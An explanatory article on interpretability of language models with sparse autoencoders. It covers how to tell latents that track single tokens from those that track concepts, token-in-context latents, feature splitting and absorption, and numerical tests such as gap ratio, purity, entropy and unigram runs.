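# Token latents and concept latents in sparse autoencoders

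## What is a dictionary latent, and when does it track a token rather than a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature". To find out what a model represents at some point in a text, researchers look at which latents are active there, and they name each latent after whatever seems to activate it. Some latents respond to a single word, while others appear to respond to a meaning that quite different words can express, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

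A latent that tracks the word "wait" fires as strongly in "please wait by the entrance" as in "Wait, I forgot to carry the one". A latent that tracks the concept of abandoning a plan would fire whenever a writer does so, whether the words are "wait", "scrap that" or "on second thoughts, the train is quicker". On worked mathematics problems the two could look almost the same, because a solver who changes course often writes "wait". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn about this case in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* A "wait" detector can separate step-by-step reasoning from other text very well, and artificially raising its activation can make a model write "wait" more often, but neither fact shows that the latent represents reflection or backtracking.

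### What the vector at a token contains

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the running vector at every token position and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, the usual input to an SAE.

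Before the first layer, the vector at a position reflects only the current token and, in some models, its place in the sequence. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions, and in models of this kind it moves information only from earlier text to later text. A few layers up, the vector at "wait" in "please wait by the entrance" still represents the token itself, but it can also contain information about "please" and whatever came before, such as the fact that the sentence is on a museum sign. It contains no information about "by the entrance" because those words come later.

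One vector therefore holds information about both the token and its context, and a latent can respond to either one or only to the two together. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a latent for abandoned plans would be unlikely to fire on a "Wait" that opens a text, when nothing has yet shown that a plan is being dropped. It would more plausibly fire a few tokens later, after the text has shown the reversal.

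SAEs also assume that a token's vector typically contains only a small subset of the concepts the model can represent, even though it encodes information from previous tokens (*AbsTopK*, 2025). If that is right, a few dictionary entries should be enough to describe the vector.

### How the autoencoder works

It is hard to understand a model by reading it neuron by neuron, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One likely explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover those combinations.

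It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each latent:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector from those numbers:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is an activation rule that sets most of the numbers to zero. The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ at that token position, and the latent is active, or fires, when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is the latent's decoder direction. When the latent fires, it adds $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction. In an invented example, the vector at "wait" on the museum sign is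 reconstructed as 8 times a "wait" direction plus 3 times a "polite request" direction plus a few smaller terms, with every other latent at zero.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $S$, penalises codes that use too much of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. For a dictionary of fixed size, a sparser code usually gives a worse reconstruction. Some versions subtract an offset before encoding, drop the penalty, or add a term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

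This loss has no term for words, meanings or paraphrases. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that standard SAEs learn to rebuild one token's vector at a time, with equal weight on every position. A direction helps lower the loss if it helps rebuild many vectors with few active latents, and a direction for the token "wait" can do that just as well as a direction for changes of mind.

The choice of $\sigma$ gives an SAE its type. Four rules are in common use:

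- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone. Sparsity comes from an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, which has the side effect of shrinking the activations that survive.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values at each token position and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.
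- BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ positions, so that $k$ is only an average.
- JumpReLU sets to zero anything below a threshold, which training learns separately for each latent, and leaves larger values unchanged. Its penalty, called L0, counts the active latents and ignores their size.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced BatchTopK because a fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of active latents, however complicated the token is. Their SAE used a single latent on some positions and more than 80 on others. After training, it switches to JumpReLU with one threshold for the whole dictionary, so the activations for one input no longer depend on what else is in the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). JumpReLU itself addresses a different problem, described by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues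 (2024) in *Jumping Ahead*, which is that an encoder often gives a latent a small positive value where it should be off. With ReLU, removing these false activations requires lowering the latent's offset, which also understates its true activations. JumpReLU's separate threshold removes them without this side effect. The activation rule matters a little for token latents, because its cutoff can affect whether a latent fires on a word in an unusual context.

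Most researchers use publicly released dictionaries rather than training their own. An SAE family is a set of SAEs that share one training recipe. The three families below appear repeatedly in the literature on token latents, and the models and sizes listed are the ones Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*

| Family | Language models | Activation rule | Latents per layer |
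|---|---|---|---|
| res-jb | GPT-2 Small | ReLU | 24,576 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B | JumpReLU | 16,384 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-8B | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | 32,768 |

The families differ in underlying model, training text and dictionary width as well as in activation rule, so a difference between two rows of the table rarely has a single obvious cause.

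### How a latent gets its name

Latents have no labels after training, so researchers infer what each one represents from the text that activates it. They run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, record the latent's activation at every token position and sort the results. The passages with the highest activations are the latent's top-activating examples, which public browsers such as Neuronpedia display with the firing tokens highlighted. Because these examples show only the strongest activations, they can make a latent look more specific than it is. For a latent that responds to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic made up 98% of the tokens on which its activation exceeded 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. In their wider survey, they sampled examples for each latent from eleven evenly spaced bands of activation to include weak activations.

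A dictionary has far too many latents for people to read through, so a language model usually labels them. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method. The researcher shows the language model texts with high activation and texts with low activation, asks what the first group has in common, and uses the answer as the latent's label. The label is then scored. Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, predict activations on 60 nine-token snippets from the label alone, then correlated the predictions with the real values. A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well.

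### From single tokens to concepts

The narrowest latents fire on one vocabulary item and its spelling variants, whatever the context. Bricken and colleagues found many of these in their smaller dictionaries, including one for the token " P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". They trained their SAEs on the neuron outputs of a one-layer model, not on the residual stream, but their dictionaries also contain examples of most other types. One latent fires on "the" in mathematical prose, which makes it a token-in-context latent. Another predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", so it is tied to a fixed phrase. A third responds to a short list of related journal abbreviations in scientific citations, mostly "pone" and occasionally "pgen" and "pcbi".

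All of these latents are lexical, meaning that surface form accounts for when they fire. The Arabic-script latent is a less obvious case because it fires on many different tokens and no list of words would describe it, but a rule about which characters are present predicts its firing fairly well. So a latent can fire on varied tokens without being conceptual.

Peng and colleagues reproduce an example of a possible concept latent from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), labeled "Byzantine Empire". The latent is active on passages that share no single token: some use the word "Byzantine", one is about clashes between the Blues and Greens in Constantinople, a French one is about "l'empire d'Orient", and a Spanish one is about an "emperador romano de Oriente". The dictionary in that work was a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE that predicts the output of a later layer instead of reconstructing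 its own input.

Latents range from those that track the token " P" to those that track the Byzantine Empire, with no natural breaks, and papers divide this range at different points. Cho and colleagues searched the 294,912 latents of res-jb for single-token latents, using the 20 strongest activations of each. Their criteria were how far the top activation stood above the next one, how many of the 20 fell on the same token, and whether that token had to begin a word. Their loosest settings gave 7,171 single-token latents and their strictest gave 148. Most of that drop comes from the third criterion. With the other two settings held fixed, excluding fragments from inside words cut the count from 4,227 to 364. Claims about how many latents are "just tokens" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether a piece of a word counts as a token.

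Ma and colleagues classify latents on a different scale. They insert the tokens that most strongly activate a latent into unrelated text and measure how far its activation rises, in units of the ordinary spread between texts. They call a latent "token-driven" if the rise is at least 0.8, and "context-dependent" if it is below 0.2 or not statistically significant. Two intermediate classes cover the rises in between. These cut-offs are conventional effect sizes and don't correspond to any known boundary inside the model. A "context-dependent" latent also isn't necessarily conceptual, since a latent for "the" in mathematics might well be put in that class.

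### Two conditions for a concept latent

A latent should be named after a concept only if it fires on different wordings of that concept, including wordings that share no distinctive vocabulary. It must also not fire when the same words appear without that meaning.

The abandoned-plan example shows why both conditions are necessary. The plain "wait" latent fails both, because it does not fire on "scrap that" and does fire at the museum entrance. A latent that fires on "wait" only when the writer is correcting a mistake would meet the second condition, since it would not fire at the entrance, but it would fail the first, since it still would not fire on "scrap that". A latent for a long list of words ("wait", "actually", "hmm", "scrap") has the opposite problem. It fires on many rewordings of a change of mind, but also on "she actually enjoyed the film".

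Ma and colleagues set similar criteria for what they call a genuine reasoning feature. It must not fire on ordinary text just because the text contains expressions such as "therefore", and it must stay active when someone rewrites a piece of reasoning in another style without changing the logic. They also require it to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, but researchers usually pick such latents by this property already, and a latent that only detects the word "wait" can have it.

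Bricken and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction earlier. They called a latent specific if the context is usually present when the latent is on, and sensitive if the latent is usually on when the context is present. They put more effort into specificity because they wanted to show that latents, unlike neurons, do not respond to many unrelated things. Sensitivity matters just as much for telling token latents from concept latents. A latent for "the" in mathematics could be perfectly specific to mathematics, but "mathematics" would still be the wrong name for it because it is off for most of the words in mathematical text.

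The Byzantine latent has so far met only part of the test. Its list of passages is good evidence that it meets the first condition. But the list contains only texts on which the latent fired, so it doesn't show whether the latent would also fire on "byzantine" in a complaint about tax forms.

The first condition may be too strict, because a model may spread one meaning over several latents. In five of the examples that Bricken and colleagues inspected, the Arabic-script latent did not fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could also be distributed over many latents, or could take a form that no single latent captures. A latent that fails the conditions therefore shouldn't be called a concept latent, but the model may still represent the concept in some other way.

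## What is a token-in-context latent?

A token-in-context latent fires on a particular token, but only in a particular kind of text. For example, the latent for "the" in mathematical prose does not fire when "the" appears in a recipe.

The idea goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken and colleagues found far more of these latents than they had expected. Earlier work had reported some examples, but one of their larger dictionaries contained over a hundred latents that fired mainly on "the", each in a different sort of text. Other common tokens, such as "a", "of" and the full stop, also had multiple latents of this kind.

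### The latents in the one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries on the one-layer model, which had 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents through 4,096 and 16,384 to 131,072. The latent for "the" in mathematics comes from the smallest dictionary.

A language model gives every vocabulary item a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that item more likely to come next. In a one-layer model, each latent shifts the logits roughly in proportion to its activation, so it is fairly easy to see from the weights which tokens a latent promotes. The mathematical "the" latent promotes nouns such as "denominator" and adjectives such as "latter". It fires most strongly on "the", but also on words like "this" and "special" when a mathematical noun phrase is likely to follow.

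Bricken and colleagues most thoroughly tested latents for contexts that a program can recognise from the characters alone: Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (binary data written as letters and digits). Over 40 million tokens, the Arabic latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with a character-based score. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding the latent at its highest observed value while the model generated text changed the output in line with the label. In a second model trained from a different random start, they found a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's.

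The "the" latents were not tested this way. No simple rule about characters identifies mathematical prose, so the evidence for these latents comes from the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote, and tests of whole dictionaries. In one of those tests, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. They still found many single-token latents, for words such as "span" and "file", but could not make sense of the rest. A readable latent for "the" in mathematics therefore probably depends on something the model has learned, whereas a single-token latent may not.

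A few months earlier, Smith (2023), in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, had tested one token-in-context latent more directly. The latent, from a small open six-layer model called Pythia-70M, fires on the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, but not on the one that closes it. On a sum of money ("$ 100 billion tariff") its activation was only 0.14, compared with 5 on one of its top examples. Smith then put each vocabulary item in turn before the phrase "for all $". The items that raised the activation most were ones that end a LaTeX formula, while those that lowered it most were related to money. The dollar sign was the same each time, so only the context could have caused the difference.

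### How much is token and how much is context?

Suppose that half of the positions in a corpus hold the word "the", half are in mathematical passages, and the two properties are independent, so each of the four combinations covers a quarter of the positions. Suppose also that three latents each have an activation of 8 when they fire and 0 otherwise. The table splits the variance of each latent's activation into the part that the token alone predicts, the part that the context alone predicts, and the part that depends on their combination.

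| The latent fires on | Total variance | Token | Context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every "the" | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| every token of mathematics | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| "the" in mathematics only | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The third latent fires on a quarter of positions, and its average activation is 2. The average is 4 when the token is "the" and 0 when it is any other word. Both values differ from the overall average by 2, so the token accounts for 2² = 4 units of variance. By the same reasoning, the context accounts for another 4. The remaining 4 units are the interaction, which no sum of a token effect and a context effect can reproduce. The best such sum predicts 6 for "the" in mathematics, where the true value is 8, and −2 for other words outside mathematics, where the true value is 0.

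This third latent depends on the word "the", but it isn't purely lexical, because it is off for half of that word's occurrences. It is also off for half of the mathematical text, so it isn't a concept latent for mathematics either.

The equal thirds come from the invented frequencies. If "the" made up 5% of tokens and mathematics 5% of the text, the token and the context would each account for about 5% of the variance and the interaction for about 90%. A latent can therefore fire only on "the" and still have a small token share, which matters for any measure of how lexical a latent is.

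### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues call it "feature splitting" when a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 latents. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text.

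The split between letters and digits comes from how the model's text is divided into tokens. Two neighbouring digits would normally form a single token, so if a token in a base64 string is a lone digit, the next token is almost certainly not a digit. The digit latent promotes much the same tokens as the letter latent, but gives far less weight to digits. A general latent for base64 has split into latents for particular tokens within base64 text.

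Token latents can also split by context. Bricken and colleagues were at first puzzled by the single-token latents in their smaller dictionaries, because a model can learn what tends to follow a token such as " P" without using any of its neurons. In larger dictionaries they found many " P" latents, each for a different context and with different effects on the predictions. They concluded that the model had been treating " P" differently in different contexts all along, and that the small dictionary had too few latents to show it. On this account, splitting a token latent by context and splitting a context latent by token both produce token-in-context latents.

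The latents for "the" in mathematics also split further. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has one for machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory, which promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Latents from a small dictionary can merge as well as split in a larger one, so they do not form a simple tree.

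It's unclear where this splitting ends. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return blurred versions of them. A January 2024 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the team kept finding interpretable latents without clear evidence that they were the true ones, and that splitting makes this less surprising. The number of latents for "the" in a dictionary therefore depends partly on the width researchers choose for it.

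### Absorption

Splitting replaces a general latent with narrower ones, whereas absorption leaves a general latent that looks intact but fails to fire on certain words. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues introduced the term "absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024) after studying latents that seemed to detect the first letter of a word.

"A is for Absorption" takes its main example from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent because it fires on most tokens that start with S, but it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead.

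Chanin and colleagues then checked whether latent 1085 was supplying the missing information. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the residual stream, and compared its direction for S with the decoder directions of the two latents. Latent 1085 was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe as latent 6510, but on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. This effect disappeared when they removed the part of latent 1085 along the probe direction before setting the latent to zero.

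The pressure for sparsity causes this. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with separate latents for the two properties needs both to be active each time the word appears. If $s$ is the "starts with S" direction and $w$ is the direction specific to "short", the "short" latent can instead have the decoder direction $w + s$, and the general latent can stay off on that word. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active latent instead of two.

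Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy setting with four known directions and an SAE with four latents. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that the second direction occurred only with the first. The first latent then fired only when the first direction was present without the second, and the second latent's decoder became the sum of the two directions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes the same pattern across several toy-model studies, in which SAEs can recover the true directions in favourable conditions but show splitting and absorption when some directions are nested inside others.

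Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure undercounts absorption because it only counts cases where the general latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved information about the first letter to the position where the model answers.

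Most of this evidence is about spelling, and "starts with S" is itself a lexical property. *Tree SAE* (2026), a more recent method for learning general and specific latents together, still uses the first-letter task to measure absorption. But the argument from sparsity also applies to meanings. A latent for abandoned plans could fire on many wordings but stay off on "scrap that" because "scrap" has its own latent that also carries the meaning. The gaps in a conceptual latent would then depend on which words have such latents, and someone who looked only at its top-activating examples would miss those gaps.

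Sparsity can also favour the general latent over the specific ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, also calls this absorption, although here the specific latents are the ones that vanish, as when "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. In Zhang's idealised model, the shared direction is cheaper when the price $\lambda$ of each active latent exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

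where $k$ is the number of specific concepts active at once and $\alpha$ is the size of what the shared direction leaves out for each of them. The formula makes sense as a comparison of costs. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$, while a single shared one costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $k\alpha^2$. With two active concepts, the threshold is $2\alpha^2$. With only one, there is no threshold, because the specific latent costs the same as the shared one and reconstructs the vector better. A position holds only one token, so for alternative words such as "apple" and "pear" the count will often be one. The formula then gives a wide dictionary no reason to prefer "fruit" to a separate latent for each word.

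### Why would a model represent the pair?

The same pressure could produce token-in-context latents. Bricken and colleagues contrast two codes a model could use for "the" in a physics paper. A compositional code represents "the" and physics separately, and both representations are active at once. A local code has a single representation for the pair. A local code is the obvious choice for a word like "die", which is an article in German and a verb or noun in English. It is much less obvious why a model would need one to distinguish "the" in physics from "the" in mathematics.

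One possibility is that the model uses a compositional code and the SAE turns it into a local one, because one active latent is cheaper than two. A better training method might then recover "the" and physics as separate latents. The other possibility is that the model itself uses a local code, and Bricken and colleagues believe this is true to some extent. Their argument is about predictions. If "the" and physics have separate representations that each act on the logits, the change in the logit of a next word $w$ is a sum:

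$$\Delta_w = a_w\,[\text{token is "the"}] + b_w\,[\text{text is physics}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A large $a_w$ for "Lagrangian" would promote that word after "the" even in a recipe, and a large $b_w$ would promote it after every word of a physics paper. A representation of the pair can add a term that applies only when both conditions hold, so the prediction can be sharper. This is the same interaction as in the variance example, but in the model's output.

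The argument gives a good reason for a model to have such representations, but it doesn't show how much of the "the" family they account for. Simply adding the separate effects of "the" and physics already provides much of the needed boost to physics nouns, since "the" promotes nouns in general and physics promotes physics words in general. The argument is also strongest for one-layer models, the kind in which the latents were found. There, the neurons' outputs go straight to the logits, so any combining has to happen by then. In the middle of a deep model, the residual stream can represent "the" and physics separately, and later layers can combine them.

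### Describing a latent by what it promotes

Bricken and colleagues note that every latent in their model can be described by the inputs that activate it or by the tokens it promotes. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that the second description should come first. The commenter's example was a latent that Claude had labelled as firing on "the", especially in materials science writing. That is a strange category of input, but it makes sense because the latent promotes words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering", which very often come right after "the" in the materials science papers in the training text.

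This reading explains why the mathematical "the" latent also fires on "this" and "special", which a label based on the word "the" cannot explain. It also explains why base64 digits have their own latent, since they differ from other digits in what can follow them. And it helps explain why there are so many "the" latents, because different nouns follow "the" in different subjects.

Promoting likely next words doesn't make a token-in-context latent a concept latent. It promotes a set of words, and a latent that promotes "magnetic" after "the" may be inactive elsewhere in a discussion of magnetism. This effect also doesn't show whether the model or the SAE combined "the" with the subject matter.

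The promoted tokens can also be hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues compared the latents for journal abbreviations such as "pone" in their two models. The latents' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the logits were negatively correlated. The only token that both latents promoted strongly was the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and the rest looked like noise. So describing a latent by the tokens it promotes works only for the few it promotes strongly.

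In deeper models, a latent can affect the output through later layers as well as directly, so we may learn little from its direct effect on the logits. Smith found nothing meaningful in the tokens directly promoted by the LaTeX dollar-sign latent, which is in layer 2 of its model, or by ten other latents. However, removing the LaTeX latent from the model appeared to change the predictions only for LaTeX-related tokens.

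## Which measurements on activations and weights identify token latents?

A dictionary has too many latents to sort by eye, so researchers have devised numerical tests for token latents. Most of the tests start from the places where a latent fires and the token at each one. These data can show that a latent is specific to a token, in Bricken and colleagues' terms, but not that it is sensitive to that token, because they leave out the token's occurrences where the latent stayed off. A latent that fires on "wait" only when a solver changes course could be 100% specific to "wait", just like an ordinary token latent for "wait", and still fire on only 5% of the word's occurrences.

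### Gap ratio, lexical purity and the complete-word rule

The three conditions that Cho and colleagues set for single-token latents apply to a list of each latent's 20 top-activating tokens. The first two have exact formulas:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1} \qquad\qquad \text{purity} = \max_t \frac{n_t}{20}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations in the list, and $n_t$ is the number of times the word $t$ appears in the list. The purity calculation excludes differences in capitalization and leading spaces, and the program also merges words that share a stem. The third condition is that the token has the tokenizer's start-of-word marker, which is a leading space in GPT-2.

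Suppose a latent's two highest activations are 10 and 6, and 13 of the 20 places hold some form of "wait". Its gap is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4 and its purity is 13/20 = 0.65. Cho and colleagues use a minimum gap of 0.3 and a minimum purity of 0.6 for most of their results, so this latent passes if its token is " wait" with the leading space.

Merging by stem can put unrelated words together. One example latent from Cho and colleagues, for "Parks", has a purity of 0.64. Its top activations include "parking", which has the same stem but a different meaning, and "Recreation", which has a different stem but belongs to the same subject. The complete-word rule can reject complete words because it requires a space before them. Python programmers usually write "import" at the start of a line, with no space before it, so a latent for that token would fail the rule.

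A larger uncertainty is whether the 20 places hold the 20 strongest occurrences in the text, so that one token can fill several places, or 20 different tokens. The purity values fit occurrences better, because the latent for "Manhattan" has a purity of 0.87. With 20 different tokens, that would require about 17 forms of "Manhattan", more than GPT-2's vocabulary contains. But if the places held occurrences, the gaps should be close to zero for most of the latents that pass. These latents are in layer 0, before any context has reached the vectors, so a latent for "Manhattan" should fire about equally on every occurrence. The gap values therefore fit different tokens better. Some printed purities, such as 0.81, also cannot come from a whole number of places out of 20, so the actual calculation must differ somewhat from the formula.

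The gap ratio misses some token latents on either reading. If the list contains occurrences, a latent that fires at exactly 8 on every "Manhattan" has a gap of 0, so the test rejects it even though it is arguably the purest kind of token latent. If the list contains different tokens, the test also rejects a latent that fires equally on "Manhattan" with and without a leading space, because the gap formula, unlike purity, counts the two spellings separately.

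The gap threshold is not conservative by itself, although Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative. They simulated random activation profiles over 20 tokens and found that one in a hundred had a gap above 0.77. A gap of 0.3 could easily arise by chance, so the test depends heavily on the other two conditions. The results also depend on the source of the examples. With the same thresholds, the original export of top-activating tokens gave 364 latents using lists of 20 tokens, while a fresh export gave 219 using lists of five and 164 using lists of ten.

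### Token entropy and token concentration

Entropy uses the whole distribution of a latent's activation over tokens, so it doesn't depend on the difference between the top two values. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, add up a latent's activation on each token across its top-activating examples. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the entropy in bits is

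$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent with 90% of its activation on one token and 10% on another has an entropy $H$ of 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits. A latent that spreads its activation evenly over 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits. The effective number of tokens, $2^H$, is about 1.4 for the first latent and 16 for the second.

This calculation treats each vocabulary item as a separate token. A latent that fires equally on "import", " import", "Import" and " Import" has an entropy of 2 bits, the same as one that fires equally on four unrelated words. Merging these variants, as Cho and colleagues do for purity, would fix this.

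A concept latent can also look like a token latent when writers express the concept in only a few words, and this error is harder to fix. Suppose a latent represents abandoned plans, but in a set of mathematics solutions 90% of its activation falls on "wait" and 10% on "actually", because the solvers rarely use other words to abandon a plan. Its entropy across tokens is then only 0.47 bits, which is low enough to suggest a token latent.

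High entropy is also an unreliable sign of a concept latent. In one control, Heap and colleagues took a trained model and replaced each input token's vector with new random noise at every occurrence, so that "import" had a different vector each time it appeared. SAEs trained on the resulting activations had no consistent words or meanings to detect, and automatic labels for their latents predicted activations about as well as chance. Yet the latents had consistently high entropy. Heap and colleagues say that entropy does not directly measure how abstract a latent is.

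Cho and colleagues also report an entropy, but it hardly separates the two groups, averaging 2.23 for single-token latents and 2.28 for the rest. Both values are close to 2.30, the natural-log entropy of ten equal shares. Cho and colleagues may have counted the ten places in the list as separate outcomes, even where several held the same word. The entropy would then measure how similar the top activations are in strength, and would be a poor measure of how many different tokens they fall on.

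Ma and colleagues use token concentration, which is the share of a latent's activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{t \in T_{30}} A_t}{\sum_t A_t}$$

$A_t$ is the latent's total activation on token $t$, and $T_{30}$ is the set of those 30 tokens. A latent that fires equally on 300 surnames has a concentration of 0.1, while any latent that fires on 30 tokens or fewer has a concentration of 1. The measure can't distinguish a latent for one word from a latent for a short list of words, or from a concept latent whose meaning has few common expressions. It also depends on the corpus, so the surname latent would score 1 on texts that mentioned only 30 of the surnames.

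Ma and colleagues also report normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its largest possible value. The result depends heavily on which maximum is used. An even spread over 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits, so its normalised entropy is 1 if the maximum is for those 16 tokens (4 bits), but 0.25 if it is for a vocabulary of 65,536 (16 bits). Ma and colleagues used both measures to choose which layers to search for reasoning latents, not to classify individual latents. Averaging the measures over a layer is safer, since it doesn't require classifying any one latent.

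### Running each token alone

The unigram test removes the context instead of summarising the tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, run the model on every vocabulary item separately, with only the start marker before it, and record which latents fire. The result for latent $i$ is a set of tokens:

$$U_i = \{\,t : f_i(\text{start}, t) > 5\,\}$$

A latent with few tokens in $U_i$ is more likely to be a token latent. If a latent's activation is 9 on " Pier" by itself, 2 on " pier" and 0 on everything else, $U_i$ contains one token, because only " Pier" exceeds the threshold of 5. The threshold excludes weak activations, which Dooms and Wilhelm think are often not a response to anything in the input. It may not work for other SAE families, whose activations can have a different scale.

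The paper also tests whether these results predict what activates a latent in ordinary text. In layer 8 of res-jb, 76% of latents fired on at least one token alone. Among those, the token that activated the latent in text matched its strongest single token in 39% of cases, and matched at least one of its single tokens in 66%. These are about 30% and 50% of all latents in the layer. A latent's response to isolated tokens is therefore informative, but for about half of the layer's latents it doesn't identify the token that activates them in real text.

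The unigram test shows whether a token activates a latent without any earlier text. This is useful for a latent such as "the" in mathematics, which should stay off when "the" appears alone. But a concept latent for colour should fire on "red" alone, since the word by itself usually means a colour. Both token latents and concept latents can therefore fire on isolated words.

A token on its own can still imply a context. A document that begins with "import" is quite likely to be Python code, and the model may have learned this. A latent for "import" in Python could then fire in the unigram test, even though it would not fire on "import" in an article about trade. If its set $U_i$ contained only "import", the latent would look like a plain token latent.

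Dooms and Wilhelm's second test measures how much context a latent needs. They take the text that activates the latent most strongly and feed the model only its last token, then its last two, and so on. They record the length of the shortest ending that makes the latent fire at all, and of the shortest that brings it to 90% of its maximum. Both lengths should be 1 for a token latent. Suppose instead that a latent's maximum is 10, and its activation is 0 for the last token alone, 4 for the last two, and first reaches 9 with the last six, at 9.2. Its two lengths are 2 and 6.

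If a latent needs a longer ending to fire, that is evidence against it being a plain token latent, but it isn't evidence that the latent represents a meaning. For example, one of the res-jb latents that Dooms and Wilhelm inspected fires on "s" after a number, as in "20s". It needs at least two tokens, but a simple rule about characters would still describe it completely.

### Comparing a latent's direction with token embeddings

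Some measures need no text because they use only the weights. The embedding of a vocabulary item is the vector that the model starts from when it reads that item. If a latent stands for a token, its decoder direction $d_i$ should be similar to the embedding $E_t$ of that token. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(d_i, E_t) = \frac{d_i \cdot E_t}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert E_t \rVert}$$

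Cho and colleagues classified latents by their activations, then calculated the cosine between each latent's direction and the embedding of its top-activating token. The cosine averaged 0.67 for single-token latents and 0.39 for the others. The squared cosine is the share of a direction's squared length that lies along the embedding, so this share is about 45% for a latent with a cosine of 0.67 and about 15% for one with a cosine of 0.39.

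The difference is clear, and it comes from a different source than the one used to select the latents. But a cosine of 0.67 doesn't imply that the latent ignores context. For example, a direction made of equal parts of the "import" embedding and an orthogonal direction for Python has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with the embedding. This is higher than the average for the single-token group, so a token-in-context latent can easily pass this test.

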